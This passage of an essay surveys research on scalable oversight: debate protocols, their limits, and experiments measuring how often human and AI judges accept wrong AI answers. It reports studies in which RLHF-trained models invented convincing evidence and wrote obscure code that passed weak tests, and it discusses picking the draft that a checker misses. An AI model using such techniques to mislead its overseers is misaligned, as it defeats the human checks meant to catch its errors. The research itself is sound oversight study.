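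Barnes saw two remaining hopes. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. Alternatively, a protocol might be able to detect when debaters know a subject well enough to find an error if there were one. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by having debaters argue over whether a textbook proves one theorem using another. Only the debaters can see the proof, so they have to argue about which proof would be natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

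### An attempt to train AIs on these rules

Guan and Hou tried to teach their language models the rules of the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator. More capable models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over repeated checks.

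Training ran for up to 100 rounds. After every round, the researchers adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judging models' verdicts. After every fifth round, they adjusted the prover to favour moves that had earned more reward, such as exposing a poor estimate.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did not improve steadily either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely relevant to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it had access to the passage.

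Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, and that rules which reward honesty in theory may not lead to it under current training methods. Their experiment is too small to establish this. The prover received at most 20 adjustments in the main run, so its failure to change is weak evidence of what longer training would do. They also trained the estimator directly on the judging models' verdicts, not on its score in the game, so the game's incentives never shaped its behaviour. And the debates were short and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. But the result illustrates the gap in the theory, since a proof that a good estimator exists is little help if training can't produce one.

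### Letting the second AI reject a fragile argument

Li and colleagues designed a newer protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate probabilities. In their example of the 99 published papers, Alice is an AI that has carried out a social science project and must defend a statistical assumption. The judge will accept the assumption if most of the papers are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the papers, two thirds, meet this standard. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Without suspecting any particular paper, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding a false sub-claim. When Alice claims two thirds, the chance is at least a quarter however many papers there are.

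If Alice claims a bare majority of 50 papers, one bad paper would overturn her claim, and Bob would have to check them all. The new rules let him point out that her argument is this fragile, and she then loses immediately, even if all 50 papers are good. In the version with 66 papers, the debate continues with the paper Bob has picked. Alice has to defend her claim about that paper by splitting the claim into smaller ones, until a person can judge what is left.

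To decide which arguments are too fragile, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Whenever reversing Alice's answers to some set of sub-claims would change the overall result, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight,

t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

that satisfies this condition for all such sets. With 66 supporting papers, it takes at least 17 reversals to remove the majority, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. This is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. If the rules set a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers out of 99.

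Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's overall answer is false, correcting all of her false sub-claims would change the result, so those sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1. If the sensitivity is at most ρ, Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion, but he doesn't need to know which are true.

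The official's argument has forty steps, all of them necessary, so its sensitivity is 40 and it would fail a limit of 4. An argument from five separate load tests could pass. If all five suggest that the bridge is safe and the judge has agreed to go by the majority, at least three must be wrong for the conclusion to change, so the sensitivity is only 5/3. But the protocol doesn't protect the judge from agreeing to a bad rule. For example, if journals rarely publish papers that contradict Alice's statistical assumption, most published papers may support it even though it is false.

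### The cost of several levels

The chance of catching a false answer falls with every level of splitting. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each level, so after d levels he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false claim that a person can judge. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate 147 times would raise the chance of catching a false answer to at least 90%. This would take 147 human judgements, one per run, whereas judging every final claim would take 970,299 if each claim were split into 99 sub-claims at each of the three levels. With ten levels, the chance in a single run could be as low as about one in a million.

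An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and keep the sensitivity low wins every run, so a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. This assumes the people who judge the final claims never make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would win all 147 runs only about 23% of the time. The judge would have to tolerate some losses, and would then need more runs to distinguish mistakes in judging from a false answer.

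The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and because honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on Alice's, which makes training harder. But the two protocols cover the same class of problems, so Barnes's objection about fragile honest arguments applies to both.

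No change to the rules can avoid this cost as long as human judgement is a black box, which the debaters and the judge can question but not inspect. The limit of about 1,024 judgements for ten levels of two-way splits is one case of a general result by Li and colleagues. Suppose that the best available argument has d levels, that each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that the claims at the ends of the branches are all different. Any method that gives the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below one half, then needs at least

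(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

judgements. For 90% reliability with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 52, compared with the protocol's 147.

The proof holds even if the judge can see the whole argument, question Alice freely and rely on Bob's honest help. If the judge makes too few judgements, there is always a set of final claims that the judge is unlikely to examine but whose reversal would change the conclusion. The judge would then usually see the same evidence whether the conclusion was true or false. This doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where a person may judge only one step, because the total number of judgements includes Bob's predictions of human judgements. In that kind of debate, Bob has to go through the whole argument.

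Any better protocol would have to use something beyond the answers to such questions. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or that the protocol might use some known structure in human judgements. Mathematicians get much stronger results for computer programs because they can read the code, but the researchers think it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement.

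### Checking a stable argument without an opponent

If an argument is stable enough, the judge may not need a second AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that real debates will meet the usual assumptions that the two AIs are equally able, that the game gives them the right incentives and that one of them is truthful. They design a single-AI method whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements it relies on are wrong.

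Suppose the result can survive errors in up to 5% of these judgements. The AI first predicts all of them and sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, so it can't change an answer later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that the listed answers lead to its result. Finally, the judge picks 40 entries at random and compares them with people's actual answers. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, the judge finds a wrong one about 87% of the time, and 120 checks raise this to 99.8%. If 5% or fewer are wrong, the result is still correct. A spot check is therefore enough here, though it is almost useless against a single fatal error in a long argument. The guarantee also requires that the AI can't break the cryptography.

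Chen and colleagues think many tasks could tolerate errors if the judge rephrased questions or asked several people and took the majority answer. They haven't tested this on real tasks, and repeating questions won't help if everyone makes the same mistake. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI method of this kind can work for every task, because the judge must check every answer when the result depends on all of them.

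Their method also needs a complete set of instructions for the task before the AI begins. The judge may not have time to follow the instructions but has to know them. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI on a task that nobody knows how to do. Li and colleagues require less, because their Alice can devise the sub-claims during the debate, and the judge only has to agree in advance on how sub-claims support a conclusion. An official assessing an old bridge might be able to agree on that without being able to write down a full procedure for the assessment.

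## Explanations that convince whether or not the answer is right

Most people who ask an AI for help get an answer and an explanation from the same AI, rather than a debate or a cryptographic proof, and only the reader examines the explanation. Premise 2 then depends on how often the reader misses an error. The way an AI produces its explanations can raise that rate, even if the reader is just as careful.

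### Choosing the draft that passes

Suppose the official misses the error in only 10% of flawed arguments. If the AI writes one argument that an unsafe bridge is safe, the official will catch the error nine times out of ten. But if the AI writes 20 faulty drafts, and the official would miss the error in each with the same independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.9^20,

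or about 88%. An AI that can predict the official's reaction will show only a draft that passes.

Finding no error then means very little. Starting from even odds, the earlier judge, who passed 90% of sound arguments and 10% of flawed ones, could be 90% confident in an argument that passed. If the AI instead picks the best of 20 drafts, almost every true claim and 88% of false ones will come with an argument that passes, so the judge can be only 53% confident in a claim whose argument passes.

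The 88% assumes that the drafts are independent. If twenty drafts all rely on the same false figure for the strength of the steel, they may pass or fail together, and writing more of them helps the AI little. The same kind of selection can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone, as when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one that readers rate highest.

Training can build this selection into the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the AI to produce answers that this model rates highly. The AI learns to give good answers when people can tell them from bad ones, but otherwise it may learn to give answers whose faults people overlook.

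### Training for approval

Before anyone studied this kind of training, researchers had already found that people followed wrong explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), that found explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it is right. Si and colleagues (2023) had people check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People given explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them a case for and against each claim reduced this problem, but didn't make them more accurate than people with a search engine.

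*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training language models for approval affects the people who check their answers. The study used two small models, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

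The table shows how often these judges accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of arguments about such passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
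| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, even if a judge started at even odds and accepted every correct answer, acceptance would justify only 61% confidence that an answer was right, down from 71% before training.

The judges' comments help explain the change. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One invented set of economic statistics persuaded a reader completely. The programming model learned to write programs that were hard to follow, so the students had to rely on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often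 passed. In one case, a program from the trained model passed all of a student's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the first test a student tried.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

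How far this applies to ordinary training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model giving the rewards never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could do little except guess and make the guess sound good. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model, the full passages and better instructions. The new model's accuracy rose above 70%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the programming experiment.

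Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is true of many judges, but a developer would normally let the AI itself read the whole passage. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training raises miss rates. It is better evidence about questions whose answers nobody involved in the training can check, because the rewards can reflect little more than how convincing an answer sounds.

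### Whether an explanation helps readers catch errors

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong, for example by including a line of arithmetic that the reader can redo. Zhu and colleagues call this quality error verifiability and devised a score for it. They didn't use the share of answers that readers correctly identify as right or wrong, because that share can be high even when readers catch no errors. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything it says will also be right about 90% of its answers.

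To calculate the score, a reader first sees only a question and the AI's answer, and decides whether the answer is right. This sorts the answers into four groups:

1. wrong answers that the reader accepted
2. wrong answers that the reader rejected
3. right answers that the reader rejected
4. right answers that the reader accepted

A reader then judges the same answers with the explanations. If v₁ is the share of group 1 that this reader judges correctly, v₂ the share of group 2, and so on, the score is

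(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

A reader who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The highest possible score is 1. Because all four groups count equally, an AI can't score well just by being right most of the time, or by answering questions that readers could have checked without help.

To compare people with AI readers, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students who had passed a short test of mathematics and English. The study used 40 AI answers to competition problems, ten from each of the four groups. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight others without, with at most four minutes per answer and no pen and paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it may well be due to chance. The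 study can't show that explanations do harm, but it gives no sign that they helped these students.

The explanations did help AI readers that had to reply at once. These readers were right 55% of the time when they saw only the answer and 85% of the time when they also saw the explanation. But they also reached 85% without the explanation when they could reason briefly about the problem themselves.

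In the larger experiments, three AI models replaced the students. When answers came with explanations, the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so these results apply mainly to AI readers.

Zhu and colleagues followed two models through training, using four sets of questions. One stage was preference training, which teaches a model to favour whichever of two responses raters liked better. On school arithmetic problems, this stage raised the accuracy of the model Tulu from 66% to 82%. But among the wrong answers that readers accepted without an explanation, the share they rejected after seeing one fell from 72% to 60%. In all eight combinations of model and question set, explanations also became two to six percentage points more likely to persuade readers to accept wrong answers they had rejected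 without one.

The overall score still rose in six of the eight combinations. In every one, explanations produced after preference training persuaded readers to accept more of the right answers they had doubted. So the training seems to have made explanations more convincing for both right and wrong answers.

More accurate models also tended to score lower. The next table gives the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The last two columns show how many of the wrong answers readers rejected after seeing the explanation.

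| Model | Answers right | Score | Rejected, of those accepted without the explanation | Rejected, of those rejected without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56% | 0.65 | 48% | 84% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62% | 0.63 | 33% | 66% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 63% | 0.65 | 32% | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 71% | 0.64 | 43% | 57% |
| Grok-4 | 72% | 0.54 | 7% | 20% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77% | 0.59 | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 0.56 | 5% | 28% |

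When DeepSeek-V3 gave a wrong answer that readers would otherwise have rejected, its explanation changed their verdict 72% of the time. The trend has exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama4-Maverick was right 90% of the time and still had the highest score of all seven models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest scores there, but each score is based on only three or four wrong answers.

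Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hides the signs of a mistake. But the questions that a more accurate model still gets wrong are probably hard for its readers too, as with Sonnet's honest mistakes. The experiments can't separate these two causes. The difference hardly matters for premise 2, because either way the miss rate is highest for the models that people have most reason to consult. A reader may still end up with fewer false beliefs by using a better model, but that would be because the model is more accurate, not because the reader examined its explanations.

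### Adding information the explanation lacks

Making explanations easier to read did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in precise formal prose, or in fewer words, without changing the content. On the arithmetic problems, every version lowered the score. Zhu and colleagues also tried hedging explanations when the model's confidence in its answer was low. Hedging every explanation usually worked about as well, and neither approach helped much, because the models' confidence often didn't show when their answers were wrong.

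The two methods that worked gave readers new information. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem, noted where they disagreed and rewrote the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models tested. It is roughly the reverse of choosing the best of 20 drafts, which hides the other 19 from the reader. The method can't reveal a mistake that every attempt shares, and it didn't reliably help with factual questions.

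For those, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim in the explanation, and they added a visible note to any claim it labeled false or couldn't verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. A city could do something similar by having an engineer annotate the forty steps. But this requires a checker with more knowledge than the AI that wrote the explanation, and there may not be one for the most capable AI.

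### Accepting more right answers and more wrong ones

Even a plain explanation, with no attempt at persuasion, can make a judge less likely to reject a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 AI models that can read both images and text. Each model judged answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The researchers changed only the explanation, keeping the image, question and answer the same. The table gives average acceptance rates.

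| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The share of correct verdicts fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges' gains on right answers almost made up for their losses on wrong ones. That small drop understates the harm explanations can do. Cai and colleagues separated judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from their general readiness to accept answers. On average, judges became readier to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell which were right.

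A judge's objection deserves more weight if the judge has read an explanation arguing for the answer, but its failure to object deserves slightly less. At the average rates and starting from even odds, a rejection justifies 65% confidence that the answer is wrong if the judge saw no explanation and 70% if it saw a plain one. An acceptance justifies 57% confidence that the answer is right without an explanation and 55% with one.

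The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, ranging from threats to packing the text with information, and on average the more rhetorical arguments worked no better than the rest. But the explanation had to fit the answer. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly more likely to reject the answer, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much more likely to. The effect was stronger when the answer and explanation formed a single piece of text, as they do in most chatbot replies.

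In another test, on questions about objects in photographs, 12 of the models rejected 73% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 58% of those that came with one. When a red box also marked the object that the wrong answer named, they rejected only 50%. The box correctly showed where that object was, but this was no evidence that the question was about that object. An official could make the same mistake after finding that the AI had quoted a survey accurately, if the survey was about another bridge.

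Knowing the subject only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. On 70 easy questions, the judges gave the right answer 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation, but only 77% after reading a persuasive one. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations. Luna rejected fewer on the photograph questions, so a judge that resists persuasion on one kind of question may not resist it on another.

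Cai and colleagues also tried five changes to the judges' instructions on ten of the models, using persuasive explanations. Judges rejected 25% more wrong answers when told to decide conservatively, and 13% more when told to answer the question themselves first. The results varied widely between models. The conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 23 percentage points and lowered another's by one, so a developer would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

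### AI models that accept their own mistakes

If an AI reviews its own answer in a new conversation, the review may look like a second opinion. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such reviews on questions about medical images, using six fairly small models and five question sets. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had given them. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, they found that all six favoured their own mistakes. The odds of a model accepting one of its own mistakes were 2.3 to 8.5 times the odds of it accepting another model's. A reviewer that would accept half of other models' mistakes would therefore accept between 70% and 89% of its own.

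When Jin and colleagues asked a model to answer the question again without showing it the earlier mistake, it gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. So persuasion is only part of the explanation, since the model also tends to misread the image in the same way twice. Premise 2 clearly fails here, even though the examiner is as capable as the author. This is also a reason for caution about debates between two copies of one model, because the second copy may share the first one's mistake and so not dispute it.

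Repeating the review made things worse. Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the question set, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the reviewer's approval, and the models corrected at most 6%.

A narrower test worked better. When a fresh attempt disagreed with an answer the model had accepted, the researchers turned the disagreement into a small question about the image. For example, if the accepted answer put a shadow in the left lung and the fresh attempt put it in the right, the question was which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model answered this question without seeing either proposed answer, and its answer decided whether the acceptance stood. This overturned 24% of the wrong acceptances but also 12% of the correct ones. The improvement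 is modest, and it depends on the fresh attempt not repeating the original mistake, which it usually did.

### Looking for evidence after reading the answer

Besides reading an explanation, the official could question the AI or look up what it says. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Confirmation bias*, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on three questions out of four.

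In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then talked to the AI, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by adopting the AI's initial answers. Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. These people did better on questions where the AI was wrong, as earlier work by Si and colleagues would suggest, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall.

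Questioning the AI did sometimes expose its mistakes. The researchers looked at 72 conversations in which the AI's initial answer was wrong but the person ended up choosing the right one. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. But catching contradictions works only if an AI contradicts itself when it is wrong, and the reading model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues defended wrong answers more consistently after training. Finding no contradiction in a more capable AI's replies may therefore show only that the replies are consistent.

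The second study gave people web access and far more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. On average, they were more confident in the AI's answer after the research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of those who received a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer.

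Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Such support can mislead, because an argument for a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. In one question, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed only in the verb, so confirming that the AI had translated "at the funeral" correctly didn't help to show which one was right. Participants' research did help somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

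Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which the AI had written to help people check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help.

Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had read the AI's answers, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether reading the answer first does harm. The 106 freelancers would have scored 75% by copying the AI's answers, slightly more than they achieved with about 16 hours of research each.

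## How often judges accept wrong answers from one adviser and in debate

An official who finds no errors in an AI's argument, and whose own research barely helps, can ask a second AI to look for errors. If the second AI finds none either, that is better evidence than the official's own failure to find any, but only if the second AI misses fewer errors than the official does and the official would have heeded an objection.

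Several research groups have measured how well judges do with one adviser and with two. Nearly all used free-form debates, in which debaters argue in ordinary prose without the rules that give other protocols their mathematical guarantees. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine such debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

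In the debate version of the short-story experiment by Michael and colleagues, two people who had read the story argued for different answers, and the judge chose between them. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael. The debaters could show the judge quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and in 74% of the consultancies, in which one adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

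The judges' 74% accuracy with a consultant doesn't determine how often they accepted wrong answers. If they made all their mistakes when the consultant was defending a wrong answer, they accepted 52% of the wrong answers. If they erred equally often whether the consultant was defending a right or wrong answer, they accepted 26%. In a debate, one side always defends a wrong answer, so the judges' 16% error rate is also the rate at which they accepted wrong answers. The judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder than debates because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying outright.

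Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models and used questions about the same kind of story. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the original proposal by Irving and colleagues predicts if truth has the advantage.

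An opponent's silence is valuable in these experiments for the same reasons as in the game with the cat photograph, except that debaters reveal quotations instead of pixels. But the opponent mostly contributes passages that the judge wasn't allowed to see. The bridge official, by contrast, can see all forty steps but has difficulty telling whether step 23 is right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also used questions about mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend. Debate was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

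### Advisers who have to defend a wrong answer

Unusually, the consultants in these comparisons also had to defend the answer they were assigned, whether or not they believed it. Suppose an AI would answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly on its own. In an assigned consultancy, the experimenter makes it defend the wrong answer to 50 of them. In an open consultancy, it defends the answer it believes, so it is wrong about only 20. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right 50% of the time in the assigned consultancy and 80% in the open one, although the false acceptance rate is 100% in both.

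When judges are more accurate in debate than in assigned consultancy, part of the difference may come from the wrong answers that the experimenter told the consultant to defend. Comparing false acceptance rates removes the effect of how many answers are wrong, but an AI's own mistakes, like Sonnet's, are probably harder to catch than assigned ones. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the AIs chose their answers, and judges were still convinced by wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

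An open consultancy resembles the official's situation if the AI is honest but fallible, but an assigned consultancy is a closer match if the AI might be lying.

### A critic that is free to agree

The most detailed figures come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. A strong model, the proposer, answered a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, examined the answer and said whether it agreed. Both then made further speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, and neither debater had to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

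The researchers used 976 programming competition problems, where hidden tests show whether a program works, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a logic test. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For comparison, the same judges also ruled on answers that came with no argument and on answers that only the proposer defended, a setup called open consultancy.

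The table shows the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Answer alone | Answer with the proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 36% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 40% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 40% | 42% | 42% |
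| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 32% | 38% | 43% |

Each rate is the number of wrong answers accepted divided by the number of wrong answers in the debates. The first two figures for Gemini are approximate because the proposer's answers sometimes differed between formats. The consultancy figure in the last row is also approximate because it covers more problems than the others. The logic puzzles produced fewer than fifty wrong answers for each pair, so differences of a few points there mean little.

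Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs. Elasky and colleagues report that it cut wrong acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers; as a share of wrong answers, the cut is 23 to 28 points. Judges hardly ever rejected more right answers as a result. For the last two pairs, debate made no measurable difference to the researchers' overall score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

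Even where debate worked best, the judge accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers. With Opus, it accepted nearly half. For the first three pairs, if an answer was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the judge's acceptance justified 58% to 67% confidence in it after a one-sided defence and 68% to 82% after a debate. For gpt-oss and the small Qwen pair, acceptance justified just under 70% confidence in both formats.

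The Opus judge accepted 40% of wrong answers when it saw only the answers, 70% after hearing the proposer, and 47% after a debate, so the critic reversed most but not all of the increase caused by the proposer's defence. For this pair, the critic's main contribution was helping the judge accept right answers. The judge rejected about a third of them when it saw only the answers, and almost none after a debate.

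Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added three pairs of models working on competition mathematics to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and now count gains over consultancy on five of eight pairs. One of the new gains, for gpt-oss, has the same explanation as the Opus result. The judge scored 0.68 after a consultancy and 0.75 after a debate, but it also scored 0.75 when it saw only the answer. An official who gets a long defence from one AI and then asks another to criticise it might do just as well without reading the defence.

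### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues examined why some pairs gained in the original five and others didn't. All the models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this couldn't explain the difference. Pairs gained only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it.

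One programming problem shows how the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, behaved with and without a critic. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a total only if it was less than n. With three points, it would therefore try to build trees with totals of 3 and 4, which don't exist. Without a critic, the judge went through the problem's sample cases, ticked them off in a table and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tested a case that nobody had mentioned and rejected the program.

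The judge gpt-oss-20B had just as good a chance to catch an error but missed it. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out this case, although it got the program's output slightly wrong. The judge replied with a table that gave the program a nonexistent special rule for zero and an output of 1. It then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

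To see how common this was, the researchers had an AI model review samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. They report results for correct verdicts. The judges in the first three pairs had checked in 78% to 100% of these cases, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss, the figure was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one, so the critic seems to have made this judge check less. No person has yet verified the reviewing model's labels, but the way it applied them is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

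A critic also helps less when the judge is as capable as the debaters. When the 122B model that already played the proposer and critic replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, debate's lead over consultancy on the overall score shrank from 14 points to 3. The debates went no worse than before, but the stronger judge needed less help. Removing several warnings to be sceptical from the judge's instructions also reduced the 14-point lead, to 7 points.

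The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because they rest on just five pairs of models. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain much of the result. But the conditions make sense in terms of premise 2 of the official's reasoning. The critic's examination adds little if the critic misses as many errors as the judge, and nothing if the judge ignores what the critic finds.

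### Two examiners who miss the same errors

On the programming problems, the judge Qwen3.5-35B accepted 64% of the wrong answers when it worked alone and 33% in the debates. The critic endorsed 27% of the wrong answers. If the judge and critic had made their mistakes independently, and the judge had accepted only answers that both of them passed, it would have accepted about 18% of the wrong ones.

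Part of the reason is that judges tend to follow the critic. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's overall score in debates was within three points of the critic's. In the later post, Elasky and colleagues report that the recall of the judge Qwen3.5-35B, roughly the share of answers it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right about an answer and 47% when the critic was wrong. The questions that the critic got wrong were probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers suspect that much of their judges' work was rubber-stamping, even though the instructions told them to verify everything themselves. If a judge rubber-stamps a critic's report of no errors, only the critic has examined the argument.

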